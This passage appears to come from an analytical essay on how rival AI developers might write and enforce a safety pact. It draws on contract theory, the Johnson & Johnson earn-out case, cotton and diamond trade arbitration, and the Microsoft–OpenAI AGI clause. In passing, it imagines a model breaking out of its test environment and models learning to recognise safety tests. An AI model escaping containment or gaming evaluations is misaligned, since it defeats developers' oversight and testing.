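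Iossa and Spagnolo reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Contracts as Threats*. They show that a contract can usefully require costly and inefficient tasks if those tasks are verifiable. The parties do not normally enforce these requirements, but include them so that one party can do so after the other neglects something unverifiable. Kvaloy and Olsen (2012) likewise find that a written contract helps even when the parties keep their agreement without going to court, because the contract affects how much a party could gain by breaking the agreement.

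A pact could, for example, require a full audit every month and let the rival waive it. If the audit lowers the audited developer's payoff by 3 and carelessness raises it by only 2, the developer does better by being careful and keeping the waiver. The rival loses nothing by insisting on the audit, so this threat is more credible than a threat to stop pooling security reports. But for the same reason, the rival might insist on auditing a careful developer just to slow it down.

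The developers could avoid this by having a neutral panel read the evaluator's confidential report and decide whether to waive audits. The panel would not have to prove that a developer had been careless, because every developer would already have agreed to the monthly audit.

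## What can a "reasonable safeguards" clause enforce?

Developers could avoid some of the trouble with measured tasks if their pact required "reasonable safeguards" before each large training run instead of listing safety measures. An adjudicator would decide afterwards what was reasonable. Companies constantly use efforts clauses like this, although contract theorists have often predicted that companies would avoid them because courts cannot verify effort. In January 2026, one such clause left Johnson & Johnson owing hundreds of millions of dollars.

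### Drafting costs and litigation costs

Lawyers call a precise term, such as "run these ten tests", a *rule* and a vague one, such as "test the model adequately", a *standard*. *Rational Contract Design* (Thomas, 2025) defines a term as vague to the extent that whoever interprets it must supply its content.

Scott and Triantis (2006), in *Anticipating Litigation in Contract Design*, explain the choice between a rule and a standard as a trade-off. A rule costs more to draft, while a standard costs more to litigate because the two sides must first argue about which facts matter. They bear that litigation cost only if a dispute arises and they don't settle it.

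Suppose a rule costs 3 to negotiate and a standard costs 1, while a dispute costs 5 under the rule and 25 under the standard. The standard is cheaper overall if the chance of a dispute is below 10 per cent.

*Strategic Vagueness in Contract Design* (Choi and Triantis, 2010) applies this reasoning to company acquisitions. Acquisition contracts usually let a party withdraw after a "material adverse change", meaning something huge and unexpected that happens before the deal closes. Choi and Triantis point out that when a clause matters only in unlikely circumstances, vague wording may save more in drafting than it is likely to cost in court, although a long lawsuit can cost more than the drafting saved.

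They also see an advantage in litigation costs, which can screen information. In a pact, for example, a rival that must spend 3 to sue for 10 will sue only if it thinks its chance of winning is above 30 per cent, so a lawsuit signals some confidence. But if the rival also gains 2 from distracting its competitor, it will sue if it thinks its chance is above 10 per cent.

Thomas objects that negotiators hide information, care about their own costs rather than the joint total, and cannot do the full calculation. This objection matters for a pact because a developer that expects to be the defendant more often than the claimant has a reason to ask for vague wording, even if it makes the pact worse for everyone else.

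### Judging with hindsight

Standards also allow an adjudicator to use evidence that nobody had when the parties signed. Scott and Triantis describe a contract between Eastern Air Lines and Gulf Oil that tied the price of jet fuel to a published price for crude oil. After the government regulated oil prices in the 1970s, the published price stopped tracking the market, and the court refused to choose another. It might have chosen one if the contract had added "or any other appropriate index". A pact that names a particular safety test could fail in the same way once models learn to recognise the test.

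An adjudicator's hindsight is less useful if the promisor has to act before the uncertainty is resolved. A developer must choose its safeguards before training, when it doesn't know what the model will be able to do. If the model later breaks out of its test environment, an adjudicator may think that stronger isolation was obviously necessary. The clause should therefore require the adjudicator to judge the safeguards by what the developer knew, or could have found out, when training began.

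A standard can be harder to game than a rule. Scott and Triantis use an example from baseball, where teams rarely pay players per home run, because a player might then swing for home runs when the team needs something else. Bonuses for being chosen as an All-Star are more common, and these depend on other people's judgement of the player's whole performance. Similarly, a developer that doesn't know which evidence an adjudicator will consider important may do best by taking safety seriously in general.

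The adjudicator does not have to be very reliable. In another of Scott and Triantis's examples, a seller can save $200 by using an ordinary veneer instead of a premium one but owes $400 if a court finds a breach. If the court catches 75 per cent of breaches, the seller complies as long as the court wrongly penalises fewer than 25 per cent of sellers who comply. At exactly 25 per cent, the formula from the first section gives (0.75 − 0.25) × $400 = $200, which equals the gain from cheating. The premium veneer adds $200 to the parties' joint gain, so the clause is worth having even if they spend $100 on litigation.

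When a promisor chooses how much to do, and not just whether to comply, a fairly accurate court can even lead it to do too much, because extra effort lowers its risk of being found in breach.

### What counts as "best efforts"?

Courts disagree about what "best efforts" requires. According to Scott and Triantis, some treat it as little more than good faith, others require reasonable diligence, and some expect whatever a similar firm would do if it owned the whole business. Alan Schwartz, a law professor, found that in cases about distributors, courts generally accepted any effort above zero. A developer that relied on the phrase alone would take a considerable risk.

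*Bloor v. Falstaff* shows how a court can give the phrase some meaning. Falstaff, a brewing company, bought the distribution network of another brewer, Ballantine, and agreed to pay the seller 50 cents for every barrel sold over six years. Since this royalty made each extra sale less profitable, Falstaff had a reason to sell too little. The contract therefore required it to "use its best efforts to promote and maintain a high volume of sales".

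When the seller sued, the judge compared Falstaff's sales with those of Rheingold and Schaefer, two brewers of roughly similar size and location that distributed their own beer. Neither paid such a royalty, so their sales indicated how much a company would sell without Falstaff's reason to hold back. An appeals court upheld the ruling in 1979. The comparison fits Charles Goetz and Robert Scott's 1981 argument that an informed court should read vague terms to give the parties incentives to maximise their joint wealth.

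### How Johnson & Johnson lost

In 2019 Johnson & Johnson (J&J) bought Auris, a maker of surgical robots, for $3.4 billion and promised up to $2.35 billion more if the robots met certain milestones. Because the sellers feared that J&J would neglect the robots after the purchase, the contract required "commercially reasonable efforts" to reach the regulatory milestones. J&J met none of the milestones, and Fortis Advisors sued on behalf of Auris's former shareholders. The Delaware Supreme Court reviewed the case in *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (2026), an opinion by Justice LeGrow.

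The trial court first had to decide what to compare J&J's efforts with. Some contracts measure a company's efforts against those of its industry, but this one used J&J's own usual practice for "priority medical device products" with similar potential and at a similar stage. Only one J&J product qualified, an orthopaedic robot called Velys, but that was enough for the court to decide the case.

It then compared the treatment of Velys with that of iPlatform, the more important of Auris's two robots. The parties produced over 1.5 million documents, and 23 fact witnesses and nine experts testified. Much of the evidence against J&J came from its own files. Within days of the purchase, J&J had set up a contest between iPlatform and Verb, a robot it was developing with another company, and over 80 Auris employees had to stop their normal work to prepare. iPlatform won, but J&J decided to combine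 the two projects despite an internal forecast of a year's delay. Its chief financial officer noted that the plan looked better "when you consider what will also happen with" the payments to the sellers. Managers later told staff that the milestones had been cancelled. J&J had not treated Velys this way.

J&J replied that the contract allowed it to consider ten factors, including safety, the difficulty of regulatory approval and profitability. The Supreme Court held that J&J could use these factors to choose among reasonable routes to the milestones, but could not do things that predictably undermined the milestones.

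The same clause protected J&J when it made an honest mistake. Auris's other robot, Monarch, needed approval for use with a J&J device, and a patient died in a study of that device. J&J tried to persuade the regulator that no new clinical trial was needed, but it failed and missed the deadline. The trial court called J&J's efforts flawed but commercially reasonable.

The sellers also had to prove that the breaches caused their losses. They showed that J&J had broken a separate ban on acting to avoid the payments, but they did not show with reasonable certainty that this caused the robots to miss their sales targets, so they received nothing for those targets, which were worth up to $1 billion.

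For the regulatory milestones, the court multiplied each missed payment by the chance of approval the parties had estimated at the time of the merger.

| Milestones | Payments missed | Estimated chance | Damages at trial | After the appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First iPlatform approval | $400 million | 75% | $300 million | Nothing |
| Five later approvals | $750 million | 80% | $600 million | $600 million |

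The sellers won under the efforts clause but lost the first $300 million because of a precise term. The contract tied that payment to "510(k)" clearance, a regulatory route for devices similar to ones already on sale. After the parties signed, the regulator closed this route to iPlatform's first application. The trial court treated another route as equivalent, but the Supreme Court refused to do so because the parties could have foreseen the change and had named only one route.

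The final judgment was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented them. This presumably includes interest and about $61 million in damages for fraud over a Monarch milestone. The court entered it more than five years after Fortis sued. Such a judgment may deter a developer from racing, but it comes far too late to help a rival that has fallen six months behind, and an expert tribunal might have to act faster.

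### The same questions in a pact

A pact might require each developer to have reasonable safeguards in place before it starts a training run above a stated size. The table lists inferences from the cases above about what a rival could prove if it obtained the developer's files.

| Allegation | Likely evidence | Chance of proving it |
|---|---|---|
| The developer ran none of its usual tests | Missing test logs, compared with records of earlier runs | Good |
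| Managers ignored warnings | Emails, minutes, testimony from staff | Good, if someone wrote the warnings down |
| The developer cut the safety budget in order to train sooner | Budgets, staff lists, messages that give the reason | Good for the cut, uncertain for the reason |
| The developer chose the wrong safeguard in good faith | Experts who disagree | Poor, and perhaps no breach |
| Better safeguards would have prevented an accident | Experts' estimates, experiments on similar models | Poor |

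A budget cut alone proves little, because the developer may have found a cheaper method. Similarly, the contest between iPlatform and Verb might have looked like a sensible technical comparison without the evidence that J&J knew it would slow iPlatform down. Developers' managers may write fewer internal messages once they know the messages can become evidence. A pact could therefore require a signed record of each decision to start a large run, including any objections from the safety staff.

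It is much harder to prove that the missing safeguards would have worked. The J&J court could use the parties' earlier estimates to deal with this kind of uncertainty. A pact could likewise require each developer to record, before training, how much it expects its safeguards to reduce the risk. But a developer that foresees a lawsuit would record a low estimate.

A better solution is to set a penalty in advance for lacking reasonable safeguards, whether or not an accident follows. The adjudicator then never has to decide what would have happened with those safeguards in place. A rival can also act before an accident happens.

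The pact could also shift the burden of proof. In an ordinary civil case, the claimant has to prove the breach, which is difficult for a rival that sees little of the developer's work. Scott and Triantis describe an exception from transport law. If a shipper hands over goods in good condition and the last of several carriers delivers them damaged, courts presume that the last carrier caused the damage and hold it liable unless it proves otherwise.

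A pact could similarly establish a presumption that a developer without test records did not run the tests. A developer that ran them could easily produce the records, while one that didn't would have to forge them. The presumption should therefore raise *p* more than *q*, provided that the pact specifies in advance which records to keep.

Courts often assume that a list in a contract is complete. In one case that Scott and Triantis cite, a lease let the landlord end it "for good cause" and gave examples such as unpaid rent and serious damage. The court held that keeping a dog was not good cause, although it broke the lease. But if a clause contains only a standard, a court may find it too indefinite to enforce. Developers could combine a standard with a list by requiring "reasonable safeguards, including but not limited to" specific tests, security measures and staffing levels.

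### When the rivals are the industry

An adjudicator deciding what is reasonable will probably look at what other developers do. Triantis writes in Marquette Lawyer (2015) that parties bring industry standards into a contract when they use vague, standard-type language. But in frontier AI, the parties to the pact may be almost the whole industry, so they could lower the standard together.

Developers could lower the standard without a secret agreement. Suppose four developers each spend 10 on safeguards for every large run, and the pact requires each to match the average of the other three. If one cuts its spending to 6, the benchmark for each of the others falls to about 8.7. They can now sue the developer that made the cut or quietly make smaller cuts themselves, and cutting is cheaper. In an industry of 40 companies, the same cut would lower the others' benchmark by only about 0.1.

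Rheingold and Schaefer were suitable comparisons because they did not share Falstaff's reason to hold back. Rival developers all have the same reason to save time on safeguards, so their common practice may only show how much competition has led them to cut back. Frontier training is also so new that developers may have no settled practice for some dangers.

Developers could instead use their own past practice as the benchmark, as J&J did. LeGrow notes that this is usually easier on the company making the promise, but it can be stricter when the company is an industry leader and promises the effort it gives its priority products. A developer might promise to give its safeguards work the same access to computing power and senior engineers as its most important product launch. An adjudicator could check this from internal records, and rivals could not lower the benchmark. But a developer with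 careless habits would have an easy standard to meet, and safeguards that were adequate for its last model might be inadequate for the next.

Published safety frameworks partly address both problems. They give an adjudicator a text to compare with a developer's conduct, even where the industry has no settled practice. But many are weak, as the low scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest, and developers can rewrite them, as Anthropic did. A pact should therefore refer to the version in force at signing and let later versions raise the standard but not lower it. For each type of risk, the parties could adopt the strictest of their existing frameworks as a common minimum. They would have to choose it before any developer had time to weaken its own framework.

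The adjudicator could also compare a developer's safeguards with a statute, which the developers could not rewrite themselves. A statute would help most if it named particular acts, such as testing for specified dangers or keeping certain records. If it required only "reasonable" measures, the adjudicator would still have to decide what is reasonable. Court decisions could gradually settle that, because each interpretation of a vague term narrows its meaning in later contracts, as Scott and Triantis note. Until then, developers would need to write their own minimum safeguards into the pact.

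## Could an industry tribunal verify what ordinary courts cannot?

Fortis waited more than five years for its judgment against Johnson & Johnson. In *Private Commercial Law in the Cotton Industry* (2001), Bernstein found that disputes at the Memphis Cotton Exchange took 39 days on average between 1978 and 1991. A tribunal of other merchants, who knew the trade, decided them using the trade's own rulebook. Rival developers could set up a similar tribunal for their pact.

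Expert judges can make a pact worth signing when enforcement by an ordinary court would not. Suppose two developers dispute whether certain jobs were safety work, and a generalist court would catch half of all breaches but wrongly condemn 30 per cent of compliers. In the game from the first section, the penalty would have to be 20 to deter breaches, and a complier would expect a payoff of only 4, less than the 5 it would get without a pact. If a panel of engineers caught 80 per cent of breaches and wrongly condemned 10 per cent of compliers, a penalty of 5.7 would be enough, and a complier would expect 9.4.

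Faster rulings also make penalties a stronger deterrent. At an interest rate of 15 per cent, a penalty that a developer pays in five years deters about half as much as the same penalty paid today. A private tribunal can also hear evidence in secret, so a developer may be more willing to produce records that it would fight to keep out of open court.

Courts can still enforce such a tribunal's rulings. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992), a study of New York's diamond trade, explains that a dealer who wins an arbitration can ask a state court to confirm the award, which then has the force of a judgment. The court can set an award aside for procedural faults, such as private contact between an arbitrator and one side, but it does not review the merits of the decision. It therefore only has to establish that the arbitrators ruled, which is easy, and not that anyone broke the contract.

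### How diamond and cotton traders settle disputes

The New York Diamond Dealers Club had 2,000 members at the time of the study. They had to bring their disputes with each other to the club, and they elected the arbitrators from among themselves. Only 30 to 40 of about 150 complaints a year went to judgment. The arbitrators had ten days after a hearing to decide, and they gave no reasons. If the loser paid promptly, the club kept the whole case secret.

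If a member did not comply with a decision within ten working days, the club posted the decision and the member's photograph on its premises and informed the other diamond exchanges in a worldwide federation of twenty. Each exchange had agreed to enforce the others' judgments, so a dealer who refused to pay in New York could lose business in other countries. The club could also suspend or expel members, but it preferred suspension because an expelled dealer had nothing left to lose and might sue.

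The arbitrators relied heavily on evidence that the club's procedures created at the time of the deal. After a sale on the trading floor, a club employee weighed the stone and issued a single slip, which the arbitrators treated as conclusive proof of the weight and the sale. A buyer who made an offer sealed the stone in an envelope and signed across the seal, so the seller could not show the stone to anyone else without leaving a trace. If the buyer regretted the offer and stopped answering the phone, a club director could certify when the seller had accepted.

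Developers could create evidence in a similar way by depositing a *hash* of their test logs with a neutral body on the day of each test. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and practically any change to the file changes the code. Nobody outside the developer would need to read the logs unless a dispute arose. The tribunal could then use the hash to confirm that the developer had not altered the logs since the day of the test, but not that the developer had recorded the test honestly.

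The cotton trade had several tribunals. The Memphis exchange appointed seven arbitrators a year, who heard witnesses and allowed cross-examination. The Board of Appeals, which handled disputes between merchants and textile mills, had one arbitrator from each side of the trade. It decided cases without hearings, using briefs and documents such as telephone logs, weight slips and quality reports, with the parties' names blacked out.

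These arbitrators rarely disagreed. In Memphis, 88 of the 92 decisions between 1944 and 1991 were unanimous. The Board of Appeals could call in a third arbitrator to break a tie, but did not need one in any of its 28 cases between 1975 and 1996. Agreement between arbitrators from opposite sides of the market is impressive, though it does not prove that they were right.

### Experts who keep to the rulebook

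The cotton arbitrators mostly avoided the questions that confuse a judge, such as whether a merchant tried hard enough, although experts might be expected to take them on. The word "reasonable" appeared once in the rules for sales to mills and twice in the Memphis rules. Neither set imposed a general duty of good faith. In one Memphis case, the arbitrators wrote that the penalty was unjust but imposed it because the rules required it.

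They also gave little weight to how the parties had behaved before the dispute. Bernstein asked ten merchants who had served as arbitrators in Memphis whether they would follow the written rule or an informal understanding the parties had always acted on. Seven chose the rule, two chose the understanding, and one said it would depend on the parties.

Bernstein had found the same formality in the grain and feed trade in *Merchant Law in a Merchant Court* (1996). Traders were flexible with each other while they wanted to keep doing business, but they wanted arbitrators to apply the written terms once the relationship had broken down. A buyer might accept a late delivery from a good supplier without wanting to give up the right to punctual delivery. If arbitrators treated every favour as a change to the contract, traders would grant fewer of them. A developer that overlooks a rival's late test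 report would likewise want to know it could still insist on the next deadline.

The cotton rules also protected business secrets. A merchant could claim damages without revealing its profit margins or customers, because the award depended mainly on the difference between the contract price and the market price. For late delivery in Memphis, the buyer could claim 10 cents per bale per day without proving any loss, or up to 25 cents if it proved a larger loss. A pact could likewise let a claimant collect a fixed penalty without opening its records, or a larger penalty if it opened them and proved a greater loss.

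The diamond arbitrators used much more discretion. They decided difficult cases by trade custom, common sense and some Jewish law, and could refuse cases they considered too complicated. They could also punish dealers. When one dealer mislaid a stone and falsely accused another of stealing it, the arbitrators ordered the accuser to apologise publicly and give $50,000 to charity. But many dealers found the decisions unpredictable and complained that the arbitrators tended to split the difference. This gave dealers a strong reason to settle.

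Private tribunals therefore seem to be reliable largely because of the questions they agree to answer. The cotton arbitrators were experts, but their rules mostly required them to establish dates, weights and prices, which a patient judge could also have done. This supports the theory's prediction that parties write terms about verifiable facts, even when they can choose their own adjudicator.

The evidence has limits. Gillette (2004) reports that scholars who want courts to use trade custom reply that Bernstein has shown at most that doing so works badly under some conditions. Bernstein's *The NGFA Arbitration System at Work* (2007) finds that most trade associations' systems share the core features of grain and feed arbitration. But *Norms & Law* (2012) notes that research on these systems consists mainly of case studies. Researchers are also more likely to study tribunals that have lasted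 than ones that failed.

### A judge who only keeps records

Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a judge could sustain trade at the medieval Champagne fairs without any power to seize goods. In the model, traders never meet the same partner twice, so a victim cannot punish a cheat by refusing to deal with him again. Each deal has five steps:

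1. Each trader may pay the judge a fee to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him.
2. They trade, honestly or dishonestly.
3. A trader who has been cheated may pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made the enquiry in step 1.
4. The judge hears the complaint and awards damages if it is justified.
5. The cheat pays or refuses. The judge records any refusal and reports it to future partners who ask.

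Traders refuse to deal honestly with anyone who has an unpaid judgment, so a trader who cheats will pay the damages if they cost him less than losing future trade. The rule in step 3 gives traders a reason to keep paying for enquiries. Without those enquiries, nobody would learn who had refused to pay damages.

In the developers' game, the damages must be large enough to deter racing but small enough that a developer would pay them. Racing gains a developer 4 in one period, so the damages must be at least 4. Suppose a developer that refuses to pay gets 5 instead of 10 in every later period. If it values each period at 90 per cent of the one before, it would lose 45 by refusing, so it will pay any damages below that. If it values each period at only half of the one before, it would lose 5, so the damages must be between 4 and 5. Below about 44 per cent, it would refuse to pay any damages large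 enough to deter it. A developer that thinks the next model could decide the race may value later periods this little.

The model shows how a tribunal without force could collect a penalty. But because the judge in the model always reaches the right verdict, it doesn't show how a tribunal could find out what a developer had done.

### Would the same conditions hold for AI developers?

The cotton and diamond traders made many deals, so any trader who was excluded would have lost a lot of future business. Disputes could still be rare, as the Board of Appeals' 28 cases in 22 years show. Developers under a pact, by contrast, might start only a few very large training runs a year, and one breach could be worth more than years of cooperation. They could deal with each other more often by dividing the pact into small duties, such as monthly reports. Blacking out names would be pointless because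 there would be only a handful of developers, and the arbitrators would recognise each one from the evidence.

Standard goods also helped. The cotton trade sent disputes about quality to a separate body, and later to examiners at the US Department of Agriculture, who could grade a bale of cotton. Nobody has a comparable way to grade AI safeguards. An AI industry rulebook would also be hard to keep up to date. In 1952 a cotton official complained that changing the rules for sales to mills usually took at least a couple of years, because merchants and mills both had to agree. A safety test could become useless in that time.

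Exclusion is the condition that fits developers worst. An expelled diamond dealer loses access to stones and buyers, but an expelled developer keeps its chips and customers. It would benefit if the remaining members continued to hold back, since a developer that races while its rival holds back gets 14. The members could stop holding back too, but that would end the pact. They could also withhold something useful from the expelled developer, such as reports of security flaws, though a joint boycott might break antitrust law. Consumers have already sued four developers over an alleged agreement to slow down, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

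New competitors can weaken even an established system. According to Cotton Grower's *Harmonization of Rules in International Cotton Trade*, textile production in developing countries grew faster than respect for trade rules and arbitration awards. A pact between AI developers could have the same trouble with a new developer that has no reputation to protect and expects to gain more by catching up than by cooperating.

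### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

The closest thing to an expert tribunal in frontier AI was the panel that Microsoft and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 would verify any declaration of AGI. The two companies were partners as well as competitors, and Microsoft owned roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company.

The question went back to 2019, when OpenAI licensed only its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. According to techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the original contract became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter. OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, although it stood to gain if Microsoft's rights ended.

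A later agreement reportedly added a proxy measure. The Decoder, a news site, describes it as a requirement that the systems generate maximum returns of around $100 billion for early investors. In the report that Willison (2026) quotes in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the systems needed only the *ability* to generate such profits. An accountant can verify profits already made, but judging the ability to make them requires a forecast. Profits also depend on prices and competition, so they are a poor measure of what a system can do.

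Under the October agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until then or through 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft's announcement did not say who would sit on the panel, how sure its members had to be or what evidence they could demand.

The panel would have had to settle several questions that the definition leaves open, starting with what counts as "most economically valuable work". Suppose a system outperformed people at work that takes up 45 per cent of working hours but earns 55 per cent of all wages. It would be AGI if "most" were measured by wages, but not by hours. The panel would also have had to decide whether to compare the system with average workers or experts, and how much human help a "highly autonomous" system could receive. Better evidence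 could not settle these questions, because they are about what the contract means.

For the rest, the panel would have needed tests on a representative sample of jobs, records of failures as well as successes, and probably access to unreleased models. OpenAI would have had a reason to present its best results and Microsoft to look for the worst, which might have helped the panel if both companies could see the same records.

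The panel could guard only against a false declaration. If OpenAI built AGI and preferred not to say so, the announced terms gave neither Microsoft nor the panel a way to start the process. This would be a serious flaw in a pact that required extra safeguards once a model reached a dangerous level, because the developer would have a strong incentive to keep quiet. Such a pact would need to give rivals and embedded evaluators the right to convene the panel.

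The same agreement contained a term that was much easier to check. If Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before AGI was declared, its models would be subject to compute thresholds, which Microsoft described as significantly larger than the systems then used to train leading models. The two competitors had therefore accepted a compute limit, though only for models that used licensed technology.

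The panel existed in the contract for six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. But on 27 April OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Under it, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress", up to a total cap, and Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence through 2032. Willison infers from this wording that the AGI clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that there is no longer a panel or any formal duty to announce AGI.

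Dates and a sum of money thus replaced an event that only experts could identify, as contract theory would predict. Exame also suggests that Microsoft no longer has to depend on an abstract definition that is hard to prove. But the immediate reason for the change may have been commercial. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* reports that OpenAI wanted to sell its products through Amazon's cloud, and Microsoft worried that this would break their contract. The companies may have dropped the clause simply because they were renegotiating everything else.

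### Designing a tribunal for developers

A tribunal that includes engineers and has full access to records could judge some questions in a pact better than a court could, but not all of them. The ratings below are inferences.

| Question | Ordinary court | Expert tribunal with access to records |
|---|---|---|
| Did a training run exceed the cap? | Possible, but slow | Good, from job logs |
| Was a job during a 14-day wait really safety work? | Poor | Better, from code and messages, except in borderline cases |
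| Were the safeguards reasonable? | Fair, if the documents are damaging | Better for obvious neglect, uncertain for honest mistakes |
| When would the developer have started without the pact? | Poor | Poor, because plans are easy to invent |
| Is the model aligned? | Poor | Poor, because the developer itself does not know |

To enforce its findings, the tribunal would need a penalty it could impose by itself. The Memphis exchange's rules required a defendant to post a bond for the amount of the claim before arbitration, though the exchange did not always insist on this in later years. Developers could post bonds when they sign the pact and have a neutral trustee, such as a bank, pay out on the tribunal's order. With the engineers' panel from the start of this section, each bond would have to be at least 5.7. Developers could keep the interest, so the bond would cost a compliant developer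 little apart from the risk of a mistaken verdict.

The money could go to charity, as the diamond arbitrators' fines do, so that the rival has no reason to invent accusations. A developer that has lost its bond has nothing left at stake, so the pact should require a new one within days and release the other members from their duties if the developer refuses to post it.

The tribunal would have to read secret records without passing them to the claimant, a competitor. But the claimant would then have no way to challenge the evidence. Courts sometimes deal with this by showing trade secrets only to the other side's outside lawyers. A pact could let each developer name an outside lawyer and a technical expert, who would see the records and promise not to tell their client the contents.

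Finding suitable members may be the hardest part. Cotton merchants could judge each other because the exchange had about ninety member firms, most of which had no stake in any particular dispute. In frontier AI, many of the people who understand the evidence have worked for one of the developers or own shares in one. Even the appearance of bias can lead a court to remove a case from a tribunal, as a New York court once did with the diamond club after a letter circulated there accusing the claimant of sympathy for the Palestine Liberation Organization.

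Developers could agree on a list of 15 candidates without financial ties to any of them. If four developers each struck off two names, at least seven would remain, and a lottery could pick three for each case. A common fund should pay them, and the pact should bar them from working for any of the developers for some years afterwards.

The auditor registry in California's 2026 laws could supply candidates for this list, and the independent assessment bodies could give the tribunal evidence. If enrolment requires little more than a form, the developers would still have to check each candidate's skills and ties. Neither institution could replace the tribunal, because state registration does not give an auditor the power to decide a private dispute or take a developer's bond. An assessment of compliance with state law may also not cover the pact's terms, such as a cap on training runs.

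Finally, the tribunal would have to act while a breach could still be stopped. In Memphis, a defendant had three days to respond before the arbitrators could proceed without it. A developers' tribunal could have the power to suspend a disputed training run for a week while it reads the job logs. To discourage false alarms, a developer that asks for a suspension should post a second bond, large enough to cover its rival's losses if the complaint proves unfounded.

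## Can developers bind themselves to share information when safe outcomes cannot be specified?

Even an expert tribunal needs a contract term to apply, and no developer can yet write down what would make its next model safe. Companies that invent products together have a similar problem, because they cannot describe a product that does not exist yet. *Contracting for Innovation* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2009) describes how some of these companies leave the result open but make it a legal duty to exchange information, review the work together and take disputes to senior managers.

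A contract of this kind is called a *braided contract* because it intertwines duties that a court can enforce with an understanding that it can't. By working together on the enforceable duties, each company learns how able its partner is and whether it acts in good faith. Learning this takes time, and a company that changed partners would have to start again. Its *switching costs*, the costs of replacing the partner, therefore rise as the work goes on, which gives it less reason to cheat.

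### A drug contract, clause by clause

In 1999 the drug company Warner-Lambert and a much smaller biotechnology firm, Ligand, agreed to look for drugs that act through oestrogen receptors. Researchers typically start with 5,000 to 10,000 compounds, of which about 250 reach preclinical testing, and regulators approve only about a fifth of the drugs that enter human trials. The firms could not specify the drug in advance, so their contract mostly regulated the search. The last column of the table is an inference.

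| Clause | What it provided | What a court could check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Each company promptly discloses its discoveries and relevant technology, with monthly reports on compounds and records open to inspection | Whether the reports arrived and matched the records |
| Staffing | Each assigns an agreed number of researchers, and Warner-Lambert pays most of the cost | Staff lists and payments |
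| Joint committee | Three people from each company direct the research, meet quarterly and decide unanimously | Minutes and votes |
| Escalation | Two senior executives, one from each company, try to settle deadlocks in good faith before anyone sues | Whether they met, but hardly their good faith |
| Exit | Warner-Lambert may leave after 15 months, or after a further three years, but must then stay out of the field for a time | The departure and any later research programme |
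| Development | Warner-Lambert alone chooses which compounds to develop, and Ligand may usually take over one that it drops | Which compounds it dropped, but hardly its reasons |

The unanimity rule lets either side block the research to extract a better deal. Gilson and colleagues think the rule works partly because of this risk, since a company that could obstruct the other but doesn't gives evidence of its good faith while the stakes are still small. The escalation clause discourages stubbornness because managers dislike telling their superiors that they could not settle a problem themselves. It also helps the companies distinguish an honest disagreement from an attempt to cheat, which can look alike from outside.

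Once Ligand had delivered a promising compound, Warner-Lambert would no longer need its help and could threaten to drop the compound unless Ligand accepted lower royalties. At that point the contract relies on Ligand's right to take the compound elsewhere, rather than on trust. This right weakens the threat, especially as tests show other drug companies the compound's value.

A 2001 agreement between the tractor maker Deere and Stanadyne, which makes engine parts, leaves even more open. Deere did not have to order any parts, and Stanadyne did not have to make any unless Deere placed an order. A grading programme mattered more. Twice a year, teams from Deere graded each supplier on quality, delivery, technical support, costs and "wavelength", which included attitude, initiative and responsiveness. Deere could reward Stanadyne for a good attitude that its own staff had observed, even though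 Stanadyne could never have proved it in court.

Gilson and colleagues chose these contracts to develop their theory and say that they do not know how far the findings generalise.

### What courts enforce, and for how much

Gilson, Sabel and Scott (2010) argue in *Braiding* that courts should punish clear breaches of the duty to collaborate, but not a failure to produce results. Heavy penalties can drive out the trust that the contract is meant to build. When several day-care centres began fining parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw the fine as a price. A company that fears a ruinous claim may also stop admitting that it is behind schedule.

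The amount a developer owes for withholding promised information depends on how damages are measured. Suppose a developer spends 2 preparing joint safety tests that would be worth 10 to it if they succeeded, and its partner then refuses to share its own results. *Reliance damages* would refund the 2. *Expectation damages* would pay the full 10, although nobody knows whether the tests would have succeeded.

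In the *Matterhorn* case (2002), Swatch had given Matterhorn the exclusive right to look for shops at thirty possible sites and had promised to consider its applications in good faith. Swatch then took four months over an application for Vail and rejected it for improper reasons. A US court awarded Matterhorn the smaller sum, which covered what it had spent on investigating sites but not lost profits, because the shop might never have opened. Other courts have been less careful, and according to Gilson and colleagues, some decisions invite claims for expectation damages, or for damages when the partners merely fail to agree on a final deal.

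The companies in *Eli Lilly v. Emisphere* (2006) were working together on chemical carriers that would let patients swallow protein drugs instead of injecting them. Emisphere supplied the carriers and a great deal of confidential knowledge. After several years, Lilly decided, in the court's words, that it "really did not need Emisphere any further" and used the carriers in its own secret research. The court held that this broke the contract and that Lilly had forfeited its investment in the joint project.

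Gilson and colleagues call this a "low-powered" sanction because the court only forbade Lilly to cheat and did not require it to produce a drug. The term is a little misleading because it describes the duty the court enforced rather than the size of the penalty, and losing several years' investment is a serious penalty.

A dispute over Intel is closer to the position of AI developers. Intel ran a programme that gave computer makers the advance details of its chips they needed to design their next machines. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused Intel of cutting off three customers, Digital, Intergraph and Compaq, to gain an advantage in patent disputes. The settlement barred Intel from withholding details for this purpose, but did not require it to supply companies that made competing chips. Rival AI developers could therefore expect little help from this precedent unless they had promised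 in a contract to share information.

### Do other innovative companies behave this way?

In a 1963 study, Stewart Macaulay found that businesses seldom used contract law to manage their dealings. For *Scaffolding*, Hadfield and Bozovic (2012) interviewed companies to see whether this was still true, and found that it largely was outside innovative industries. Companies in innovative industries relied heavily on formal documents and legal advice to plan and manage their relationships, but they too did not go to court, and relied on reputation, repeat business and shared norms.

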